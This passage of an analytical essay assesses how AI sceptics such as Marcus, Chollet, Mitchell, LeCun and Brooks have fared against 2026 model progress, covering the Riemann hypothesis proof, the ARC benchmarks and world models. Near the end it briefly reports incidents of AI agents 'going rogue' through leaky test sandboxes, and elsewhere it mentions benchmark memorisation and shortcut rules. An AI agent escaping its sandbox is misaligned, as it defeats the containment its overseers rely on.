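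On the second of Marcus's two possibilities, Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. If the model had relied on Lean to sort good proofs from bad, one would expect nearly all of them to have one. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* (2026) includes a statement from OpenAI about the order of work on an earlier, smaller set of results. The model first found the arguments, people then prepared manuscripts with its help, and the model translated each argument into Lean only after that. For those problems, at least, Lean confirmed what the model had already worked out. Marcus could still be right that Lean mattered earlier, if developers used it to reward correct proofs during training. OpenAI has not described the training, so this remains possible, and it is the best remaining reason to take his October question seriously.

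### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, and Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, "This is truly, genuinely amazing." The rest of the essay gives reasons not to make too much of it.

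First, he said, AI did not do it alone. Alpöge guided Claude for months, and Marcus doubted that current AI could have managed without him. He inferred that AGI had not arrived, since it would not have needed a guide. That inference is sound, but it leaves largely open how much of the work each of them did. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Even if AI needs human guidance this year, it may not need it next year.

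Marcus's second point was that the proof ran to 250,000 pages and, as far as he had heard, introduced no new technique or concept. The length was out of date within days. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which is about 1,100 pages at the original number of lines per page. Marcus's claim about new ideas has better support. McBurnett also quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

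Marcus mainly emphasised the resources available to Alpöge and Claude. Lean came with mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds if not thousands of people had built over several years. Medicine and business have no comparable library. Above all, a computer can check with certainty whether a proof is correct, but nothing can do that for a diagnosis or a business plan. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods which depend on verification would help mathematics more than other fields.

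This is his most substantial argument, and it is supported by Epoch AI, which doubts that progress has sped up on hard-to-check tasks. Reasoning training depends on a program that can mark millions of answers. When an expert needs an hour to mark one answer, and two experts may disagree, there is much less feedback to train on.

But Marcus's argument is less reassuring than he thinks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Yudkowsky agrees that the methods should carry over to whatever people can definitely test, but adds that this includes improving AI. People can check whether a program passes its tests and whether a new training method raises a model's scores. If he is right, a limit that holds for medicine might not hold for AI research, and better AI might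 then make progress on medicine. Yudkowsky also notes that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, for about 30 years, as a sign of dangerously capable AI, which makes it hard to argue that AI had simply picked famous problems that happened to suit it.

AI has also been of some use where nobody can check an answer mechanically. Furman's estimate for the Council of Economic Advisers concerns memos and policy analysis, which have no software like Lean to check the answers. Neither his estimate nor Marcus's claim that the Riemann work may lack the generality people hope for is based on a trial. Both sides would need to measure AI's performance on tasks that are hard to check, and performance on such tasks is hard to measure.

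Like Mitchell in July, Marcus made the comparison with Deep Blue, whose victory he called an amazing use of brute force. The comparison overlooks that Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model. The same family of models powers Claude Code, which Marcus had praised in the spring for an entirely different kind of work. "Brute force" also fits the 17 million lines better than it fits OpenAI's October results, each of which took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000 according to Leech and colleagues. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) instead suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37", after the move by DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 that expert Go players at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo was also a specialist system, so this precedent doesn't refute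 Marcus on generality. Yates's claim is about mathematics, where he thinks AI has now overtaken people.

Marcus also found some support in the financial markets, where Anthropic's shares barely moved in after-hours trading. He quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. Kahn is right about the proof, but a few days of share prices can't show whether a model able to help produce it is also better at tax returns.

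### The error he admits, and the forecasts still open

Since August 2023, Marcus had warned that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. A week before the Riemann announcement, he conceded in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that he "didn't get *everything* right" (Marcus, 2026). Inflated valuations had lasted much longer than he expected, and he was "really surprised". His admitted error concerned the patience of investors, whom he still considered irrational, not what the models can do.

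Marcus thought that the end had finally come, and listed falls over six months of 29 per cent for the chipmaker Nvidia and 54 per cent for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. These falls are poor evidence about AI's usefulness, because he attributed much of the drop to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive and to an election. Separately from share prices, he argues that profits remain elusive while training costs rise, and that companies which replaced staff with AI have had to rehire people. He grants that there is an argument that reliability is improving, but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) listed disinformation, phishing and a wave of hacking as harms, but noted that the effects on employment had been more modest than some people expected.

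Marcus has conceded that AI systems are more capable than they were and can do some remarkable things, but he has not said that they reached this point sooner than he expected. He called the Riemann news "stunning" without comparing it to any forecast of his own. He rejects extrapolation on principle.

One of Marcus's dated forecasts does look less safe now. In Fortune in June 2022, Marcus and Vivek Wadhwa (2022) listed five things that Marcus was prepared to bet AI would not do by 2029: understand films, understand novels, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, and convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. By August 2026 OpenAI's model was converting its own new proofs in this way. Converting arbitrary proofs is harder, since they include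 any published proof, even one that leaves a good deal to the reader. But with more than two years left, AI is much nearer to that goal than a reader of the 2022 article would have guessed.

The same task is on a longer list that Marcus drew up for a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can perform eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Marcus also forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the ten by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, posted on 2 September 2026, he put the number solved so far at "approximately zero". A count of one would have been easier to defend, given what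 OpenAI had reported the month before. But Brundage needs eight to win, and a panel of judges will have to decide what "arbitrary" means.

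## Do the researchers who test abstract reasoning now credit the models with it?

To avoid disputes over wording, François Chollet and Melanie Mitchell test machines on puzzles with a single right answer. Chollet, a software engineer who spent years at Google, designed the best-known test of abstract reasoning in AI. In December 2024 he credited a new OpenAI model with the ability the test measures, and called the result surprising. Mitchell has not gone that far. Her research group found that models often reach the right answer by a rule that few people would think of, and she thinks the difference matters.

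### How an ARC puzzle works

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) dates from 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, followed by a new input. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to the new input.

In a made-up puzzle with grids one cell high, the first example shows green, red, blue becoming a single red cell. The second shows yellow, yellow, blue, yellow, yellow becoming a single blue cell. The new input is blue, red, green. Most people will answer red, because the obvious rule is to keep the middle colour. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

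Chollet wanted to measure how well a system handles new problems. Given enough examples, developers can train a program to any level of skill at a known kind of task, so a high score on a familiar exam may show only that the program was trained on similar questions. In ARC each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret so that nobody can train a model on them. The rules require very little knowledge of the world beyond what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that a scene consists of objects and that one thing can be inside another. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2019 passage in which Chollet argued that such a test allows a fair comparison between AI systems and people.

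Chollet acknowledged a weakness in the design. A program could score about 50 per cent on the first version without any insight, by trying a vast number of candidate rules.

### What Chollet granted to OpenAI's o3

Language models did far worse than that. GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 scored close to zero, and GPT-4o reached 5 per cent in 2024. Chollet's explanation was that a language model stores millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. When someone types a prompt, the model fetches and runs the program that fits, a procedure he calls "memorize, fetch, apply". In his view, the right training data can make a model as skilled as anyone likes at any task, but it has no program to fetch when the task is new.

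He also said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, dates the remark to 2024. TechRadar reprinted it in October 2026, in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, where a reader could easily take it for his opinion of that autumn's models. By the end of 2024, Chollet was already writing about an OpenAI model in a very different tone.

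The model was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the competition, tried it on 100 secret puzzles. When o3 generated six attempts at each puzzle, it got 75.7 per cent right at about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it got 87.5 per cent right at about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. The human standard is lower than many accounts of ARC imply, because people averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier public set.

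In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet conceded that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, which he had said language models could not do. He called o3's result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities", noting that scores had taken four years to rise from zero to 5 per cent, and said that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating.

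Chollet did not admit an error, though. He thought o3 proved him right, since nobody could have got such scores by running GPT-4 on more computers. In his view, a system that adapts to novelty needs a stock of programs and a way to combine them into a new one. He thought o3 did the combining by searching through possible chains of reasoning, with a second model judging which were promising. He said this was speculation, but it let him describe o3 as related to the method he had long recommended, in which a neural network guides a search for programs.

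This defence depends on how o3 worked. If the search ran outside the network, Chollet could fairly call o3 a new kind of system. But if o3 was mainly a language model that had gone through reasoning training, much of what he called a change of architecture was a change of training, and the kind of network he had described as a store of memorised programs had learned to combine those programs. In that case his forecast about scaling would still hold, but his account of what these networks can learn would look too pessimistic.

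There were also reasons to discount the score. OpenAI had trained this o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. Chollet also listed two ways o3 fell short of his preferred method. It wrote its programs in ordinary language, so it could not run them to check them, and he believed it relied on examples of reasoning that human experts had labelled.

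He did not accept that o3 was AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. He expected it to score below 30 per cent on the next version of ARC, while a smart person would still score over 95. He gave no date for AGI in the post, but wrote that it will have arrived when it is impossible to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

Chollet's concession applied to reasoning models, and he continued to criticise scaling through 2025. According to The Decoder, he cited GPT-4.5, which was much larger than its predecessors but reached only about 10 per cent on ARC. In the abstract of a talk that year, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that large-scale pretraining (the text-prediction stage) "has plateaued on true generalization".

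### Two harder tests

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the original puzzle format but is harder for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition got 24 per cent at $0.20 a puzzle. By December, other systems had reached 40 to 50 per cent. In a Fast Company article that a member copied into the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, someone describes the tactic behind the rise as "preemptive brute forcing", which means guessing every possible puzzle in advance. On that view, developers had found a way to memorise a test designed to prevent memorisation. Chollet told the magazine he expected the same to happen to the third version, at greater expense.

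The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out on 25 March 2026 and dropped the worked examples. It is a collection of small turn-based games in which players are given no instructions, rules or goal. They have to try actions, work out from the results what counts as winning, and apply what they learn to harder levels. ARC Prize (2026) announced that people could complete all of the games and that the best AI scored 0.26 per cent. The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the AI used with the median for people who completed that level the first time they played it. The median leaves out people who gave up, so the AI is compared with somewhat better players than the average person.

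For months the models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's model and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 per cent. A sceptic could reasonably have taken these figures as proof that language models cannot explore.

But two groups showed that summer that the figures depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. OpenAI was puzzled that a model able to solve open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games, and found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, with that reasoning kept and long histories condensed, GPT-5.6 Sol went from finishing one level of one game to finishing all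 six.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has a model write a program that simulates each game, test it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude models using the harness scored 99 per cent on the public games and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent, without any changes to the models themselves. These scores are weaker evidence about the models than they look, because the team supplied the scientific method that the models followed. The researchers also reran low-scoring games with a second model or setting and kept the better result.

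GPT-6 Astra's results in September are harder to explain away. It scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's adapter, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI advertised the higher number. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasised the gap, which is a fair criticism of the advertising but a less convincing one of the model. The adapter gives Astra a better memory, not a strategy for the games, and most people would also play badly if they forgot their thoughts after every move. Even the lower score is eight times what GPT-5.6 Sol scored under comparable conditions two months earlier.

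ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also contains the nearest thing to an admission of error from Chollet's side. The foundation had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because even an AI that finished a game might need far more exploration to do so. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. The foundation still believes that brute-force methods waste moves, but it found that once the best models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people. It called Astra a step-function change, as Chollet had called o3. The foundation wrote this, and Chollet reviewed it before publication.

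The foundation declined to call Astra AGI, as it had said it would when it launched the test, because the games are small and fully predictable and have fixed goals, unlike the real world. In the spring, a member of the forum had suggested that Chollet would say companies had gamed the test and then release a fourth version. The foundation is thinking about its next benchmark, but it did not accuse OpenAI of gaming this one.

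Chollet said in 2024 that he would keep making tests for as long as he could find tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, which is a decent answer to readers who still call this moving the goalposts. But the foundation's ideas for the next generation include measuring open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and ordinary people don't find either easy. If the foundation can no longer think of simpler tasks that defeat the machines, Chollet's condition for stopping is close to being met. The foundation has not said so, and someone may yet invent a simple game that beats Astra. But models took five years to come near the top of the first ARC test and little more than five months to do the same on the third.

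Four teams also passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the score required for the Grand Prize, in competition results that ARC Prize published on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent. Entrants' systems run offline, so they cannot use large commercial models, and the winners have published their code. Faisal attributes the results to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test, the mixture of methods that Chollet always hoped would win. On ARC-AGI-3 the best competition entry scored 72.56 per cent, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with an adapter.

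### Mitchell's doubts about how the models get there

Mitchell has different grounds for doubt. In 2023 she and David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, published "The debate over understanding in AI's large language models" in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They set out the arguments for and against the idea that such models understand language in anything like the human sense, and proposed that there may be distinct modes of understanding, each with its strengths and limits. That allowed her to be impressed by a machine without thinking that its mind works like ours.

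Mitchell and colleagues built ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles in the ARC style, grouped around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". The grouping lets researchers check whether a solver that grasps an idea in one setting can use it in another. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, which she and colleagues published in November 2023, reported a large gap in basic abstract reasoning between people and GPT-4.

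By 2025 the gap in scores had closed, at least for the best model. Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell, gave 480 ConceptARC tasks to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model for the finished grid and the rule behind it in ordinary language. They sorted the rules by hand into those that matched the designers' idea, those that fitted the examples for some other reason, and those that did not fit. They had similar data from people, who had worked from pictures. Models usually get ARC grids as numbers, with 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on, so the researchers tested them on both numbers and pictures.

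| Solver | Right answers, number grids | Right answers, picture grids | Intended rule stated, picture grids | Right answers that rested on an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73% | not collected for wrong answers | about 7% |

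In the last column, the models were given number grids and the people picture grids. This column contains the study's main finding, which one of Claude's rules illustrates. The puzzle was to return the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one.

This strange rule solves the made-up puzzle from earlier. Green, red, blue becomes 3, 2, 1, and the second smallest number is 2, which is red. In the yellow row, the rarest number is 1, which is blue. For the new row of blue, red, green, the rule gives red, as a person would. If the new row were blue, green, red, a person would answer green, but Claude's rule would still give red. A score based only on the original row would not show this difference.

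The comparison with people is shakier than the table suggests. About 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for right answers were too vague to classify. If all of these were in fact unintended rules, the human figure would be 26 per cent, about the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true figure could be well above 7 per cent. People also saw colours, so they could hardly have sorted them by code number. Beger and colleagues grant that nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts if they worked from numbers. The models' rules also varied between runs: in a check on 48 tasks, a model's rule fell into the same category on all three attempts only slightly more than half the time.

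On pictures, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the correct grid, so they sometimes had the idea but could not carry it out. Scores alone would therefore have overrated the models on numbers and underrated them on pictures. Mitchell's group deserves credit for reporting both results, since the result on pictures is inconvenient for a sceptic.

Two members of that team also worked on a larger study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test inputs. They tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and which trail the best commercial ones. The best open-weight model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the individual answers right. It scored 83 per cent on finding the centre of something but only 33 per cent on counting. Every model got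 all ten answers right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

How damning that is depends partly on what one would expect. If each answer had an independent 63 per cent chance of being right, a model would get all ten right on about one puzzle in a hundred. If the model always either had the rule or didn't, the figure would be close to 63 per cent. A result of about 24 per cent falls between the two, which suggests that the models find the rule and apply it consistently on some puzzles.

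Mondorf and colleagues also examined the networks' internal activity. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar patterns even when the rules and scenes were quite different. The researchers concluded that the models form stable abstractions. The patterns matched the operations more closely than the broader ideas, such as "inside and outside", around which Mitchell's group had organised the puzzles. The models' abstractions may therefore not be the ones people would use.

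Mitchell calls this "alien intelligence" in the conversation with Strogatz that Quanta Magazine published on 20 August 2026, where she also described her surprise. She argues that AI works through non-human mechanisms and that researchers lack good ways to measure it. She would borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since neither can explain what they are thinking. She also compared the recent advances in mathematics with Deep Blue's chess.

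Clever Hans was a horse who amazed Berlin in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. His owner was honest and the answers were right, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans got them right only when he could see someone who knew them. The questioner relaxed very slightly as the taps reached the correct number, and Hans stopped. Pfungst had to change the conditions to discover this, because asking Hans more sums would not have revealed it.

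### Right answers, right reasons and human-like understanding

Chollet and Mitchell can look further apart than they are because people use "abstract reasoning" for three claims. The first is that a model gets the answers right. The second is that it gets them right for the reason the puzzle's designer intended. The third and strongest is that it understands the idea as a person does. A person who has grasped "inside" from coloured grids can also use it to find the spoons in a drawer.

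Scores on secret puzzles can establish that models get the right answers, and for ARC's grids and games they now have. Testing whether models get them for the right reasons requires something like Pfungst's method, where the researcher changes whatever a shortcut might depend on and leaves the intended rule alone. In ARC, the researcher could change the numbers that stand for the colours. The rule "keep the middle one" still works if blue becomes 7, while a rule about the second smallest number gives different answers. Beger and colleagues ran preliminary experiments on the first two versions of ARC and found signs that models had become too closely fitted to the standard numbering, so some of the high scores on those tests probably overstate the models' reasoning ability.

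Evidence of human-like understanding would have to be broader. A researcher might check whether models and people find the same puzzles hard, whether a model does as well with pictures as with numbers, and whether an idea learned on a grid helps with problems that don't use grids. The models of 2025 did badly with pictures. None of these checks would satisfy critics who hold that language models have no grasp of meaning at all.

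One could reply to Mitchell that a machine doesn't need to think like a person. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a system that reasons nothing like a human could meet that definition. A proof that Lean accepts is correct however the model found it. Beger and colleagues partly agree, and say that an unfamiliar way of reasoning may be an advantage in tasks such as discovering patterns in proteins. They worry about machines that work alongside people, who will need to follow a system's explanations and trust it to apply an idea in new situations. That worry is more serious where nobody can check the answer, because people then have to rely on knowing how the system reached it.

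But a method can be alien without being fragile, and Mitchell's evidence of fragility comes from models that are now old. Hans failed as soon as the conditions changed. In ARC-AGI-3 the conditions change from one level to the next, in games that the organisers keep private, so a player who relies on a coincidence will waste moves. Astra wasted fewer than the people did. Its notes contained a private shorthand for where the objects were and how they interacted, which ARC Prize described as a compact symbolic world model. Mitchell had told Riley in March that she did not think language models yet had that capacity, and that analogy was a large part of it. Astra's notes are good evidence that a model of this kind can now build a world model of a small, predictable game. They are much weaker evidence of analogy, which would mean recognising what it learned in one game in something that doesn't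 look like a game.

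## What have Yann LeCun and Rodney Brooks granted to language models?

Yann LeCun and Rodney Brooks both think a machine must cope with things like friction, weight and slippery floors before it can be intelligent in the way that people and animals are. The games that GPT-6 Astra mastered have none of these. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was chief AI scientist at Meta, and now chairs the company Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Brooks is a roboticist and former head of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He made dated forecasts in 2018 and scores them every New Year, while LeCun has mostly argued from principle.

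### The object on the table

In a 2022 interview, LeCun gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it, which everybody knows will make the object move too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, and concluded that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

GPT-4 could answer the question correctly a year later. Current chatbots can add that friction carries the object along, and that a sharp enough jerk would leave it behind. One right answer proves little, because later models may have been trained on the interview, but they also generally manage new versions of the question, such as a mug on a tray or a suitcase on a train. GPT-4 could also take in images, so it wasn't quite the text-only machine LeCun had in mind. That gives him little defence, though, since in 2024 he called the vision added to language models "basically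 hacks" that gave them no real grasp of physics.

LeCun made that remark in March 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Fridman pressed him, arguing that people joke about knocking over cups, and that enough of these jokes will contain the fact that cups fall and break. LeCun replied that most of what people learn as babies is not in text. Fridman's view has held up better, at least on the table example.

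LeCun also argued that a young child takes in far more data through sight than a large language model gets from text. He estimated the model's training text at about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, fifty times as much as the text. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so each byte holds more information. LeCun agreed, but thought this made text worse to learn from, because a network that learns by prediction needs repetition and regularity to find the structure in its data.

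### World models learned from video

LeCun wants machines to learn by watching. His world model predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A machine with such a model can use it to try out sequences of actions and choose the one that ends nearest its goal. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s, using hand-written equations. LeCun wants a network to learn the model instead.

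Predicting video the way language models predict text doesn't work well. A network can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a film. If a camera pans round a room, a network might predict a wall but not the texture of the carpet. LeCun and colleagues at Meta worked on video prediction for about ten years, and he called the attempts to predict missing pixels "a complete failure".

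LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns a video into an abstract summary, and another predicts the summary of the whole video from a version with parts missing. The summary of a windy scene can record that leaves are moving without recording where each one goes. The main danger is collapse, in which the first network gives every video the same summary, making prediction easy but useless. A version called V-JEPA hides the same region of the picture for about 16 frames. Another program could use its summaries to identify the action in a video fairly accurately, and early tests suggested that the summaries also distinguished possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing.

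That is still far from a machine that can plan a journey. LeCun's usual example is a trip from New York to Paris, which involves catching a plane, which involves getting to the airport, and so on down to the muscles he uses to get out of his chair. He told Fridman that nobody knew how to train a system to plan at all those levels.

On 29 October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study that they say shows a small model representing the world better than a language model 660 times larger. Cadot (2026) seems right to include "perhaps" in the headline, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. LeCun runs a company founded on the study's conclusion, so other researchers need to repeat the comparison. If the result holds up, he will still have to explain how larger models can write software and prove theorems despite representing the world less well.

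### Do errors accumulate?

LeCun's best-known technical objection to language models is that their errors compound as they write. A model produces one token, adds it to the text, and then predicts the next. Suppose that each token has a small chance *e* of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers, that these errors are independent, and that the model cannot recover from them. After *n* tokens, the chance that the answer is still reasonable is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1 per cent chance of still being reasonable.

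LeCun told Fridman that the independence of errors was "a very strong assumption". His formula also assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, which matters at least as much. People doing long division notice and correct their slips. If a model has a 0.001 chance of going astray at each token, and a 0.01 chance of getting back on track at each token once it has, the share of time it spends on track settles at 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.001), or about 91 per cent, however long it writes. Reasoning training rewards attempts that end in the right answer, so it rewards models for recovering from mistakes. Since 2024, models have often done better on hard problems when they write more, which is the opposite of what LeCun's formula predicts.

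LeCun also complained that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. He thought developers would fix this. In March 2024 he said that over the next few years many systems would be able to plan an answer before giving it, but that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of existing language models. They would search for a good answer among abstract representations and only then put it into words.

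Six months later, OpenAI released the preview of o1, which spends more computation on a hard question by writing more tokens. LeCun was right that the ability was coming soon, but he seems to have been wrong about the design. OpenAI said its 2025 Olympiad system still worked by predicting the next token. LeCun also told Fridman that language models would be unable to plan for situations they had never encountered, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's play in unfamiliar games.

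LeCun can reply that some AI systems are more than language models. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he said that some systems have a language model write many candidate answers and a second network choose the best. He called these "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models) and described their search as very primitive. Marcus defends himself in much the same way when he points to the symbolic tools around a model. But LeCun's criticism isn't confined to pure LLMs. According to NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026), a notice of his January interview with The New York Times, he thinks the industry is heading for a "dead end". By 2026 the industry was building reasoning models and agents. If his argument doesn't apply to those systems because they aren't pure LLMs, they shouldn't be heading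 for the dead end either.

### What surprised LeCun

LeCun, who has never called language models useless, told Fridman in 2024 that they were impressive, that a whole industry was growing up around them, and that the method behind them had produced systems that "understand language". Fridman said he could not have predicted their success from LeCun's principles, and asked whether it made sense to LeCun that they were so good. LeCun said it did. He had for years advocated self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting some parts of its data from others. But he said "there was a surprise" around the time of GPT-2, which came out in 2019: such models understood more about language as developers made them bigger. He didn't say who had been surprised.

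LeCun and Manyika first asked him what had surprised him. He began with how fast companies had adopted neural networks for speech recognition, about 18 months after the first papers. He was also surprised that "a simple form of temporal prediction works so well for text". He had been trying to get the same idea to work on video for at least ten years, and he "did not expect that its success would be primarily in NLP", or natural language processing. He concedes here that the method he championed succeeded in a field he wasn't watching. He doesn't say that it succeeded sooner than he expected, so this isn't a concession about speed. He also doesn't appear to have admitted that the remark about the table, or any other argument of his against language models, was wrong.

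He had already explained AI's progress in coding and mathematics before the proofs of autumn 2026. Like Marcus, he attributed it to automatic checking. He told Manyika that a computer can test a program or a proof, while people have to rate most other answers. People can ask endless questions, so a system that seems "amazingly smart" can suddenly look stupid on one that its training missed. He also expected AI to remain a scientist's tool for a long time, roughly like a doctoral student whose supervisor chooses the problem. The months that Levent Alpöge spent guiding Claude to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis fit that description fairly well.

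LeCun's public tone has not softened. In April he told an audience that "AI sucks" and said that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He had told Fridman much the same two years earlier. The warning is reasonable for conversation, but fluency can't explain a proof that Lean accepts, because Lean checks whether the proof is valid. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling language models a dead end in July, at a conference where he explained why he had left Meta.

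OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by 1 October, when Forlini (2026) published an interview with Yann LeCun, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, adds that LeCun attributed that year's incidents of AI agents going rogue to leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers test them. These remarks are about danger, and someone could agree with them while thinking that LeCun had badly underestimated the models.

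### How Brooks keeps score

Brooks published his forecasts on 1 January 2018, in three groups: self-driving cars; robotics, AI and machine learning; and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year until 2050, when he will be 95, and has done so every year (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Each forecast has one or more dates. "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, "BY 2030" means by then, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime. As each year passes, he colours the date to show whether he was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He never changes the original wording and adds comments in a separate column.

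Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning", which everyone would agree on, would arrive no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He added in 2018 that somebody was already working on it and that there were already published papers. He later judged that it "definitely showed up in 2023", in the form of ChatGPT and its relatives. The key paper, "Attention Is All You Need", had appeared in June 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) asked himself whether he had seen language models coming and answered, "No and yes." He had expected something big but "had no idea it would be LLMs", and a year before the 2024 scorecard he had still thought it might be neurosymbolic AI.

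Brooks scored his own forecast somewhat generously. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, a month before his window opened, but he counts 2023 because that was when the public took it up. He says he was lucky with the date. A bigger problem is that he forecast something "beyond deep learning". Language models are deep learning on a much larger scale, and in the same scorecard Brooks describes them as built on top of deep learning networks. He correctly forecast that a new wave would arrive and roughly when, but he was wrong to think it would come from a different method.

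These are the lines on AI and robots that bear most directly on the argument:

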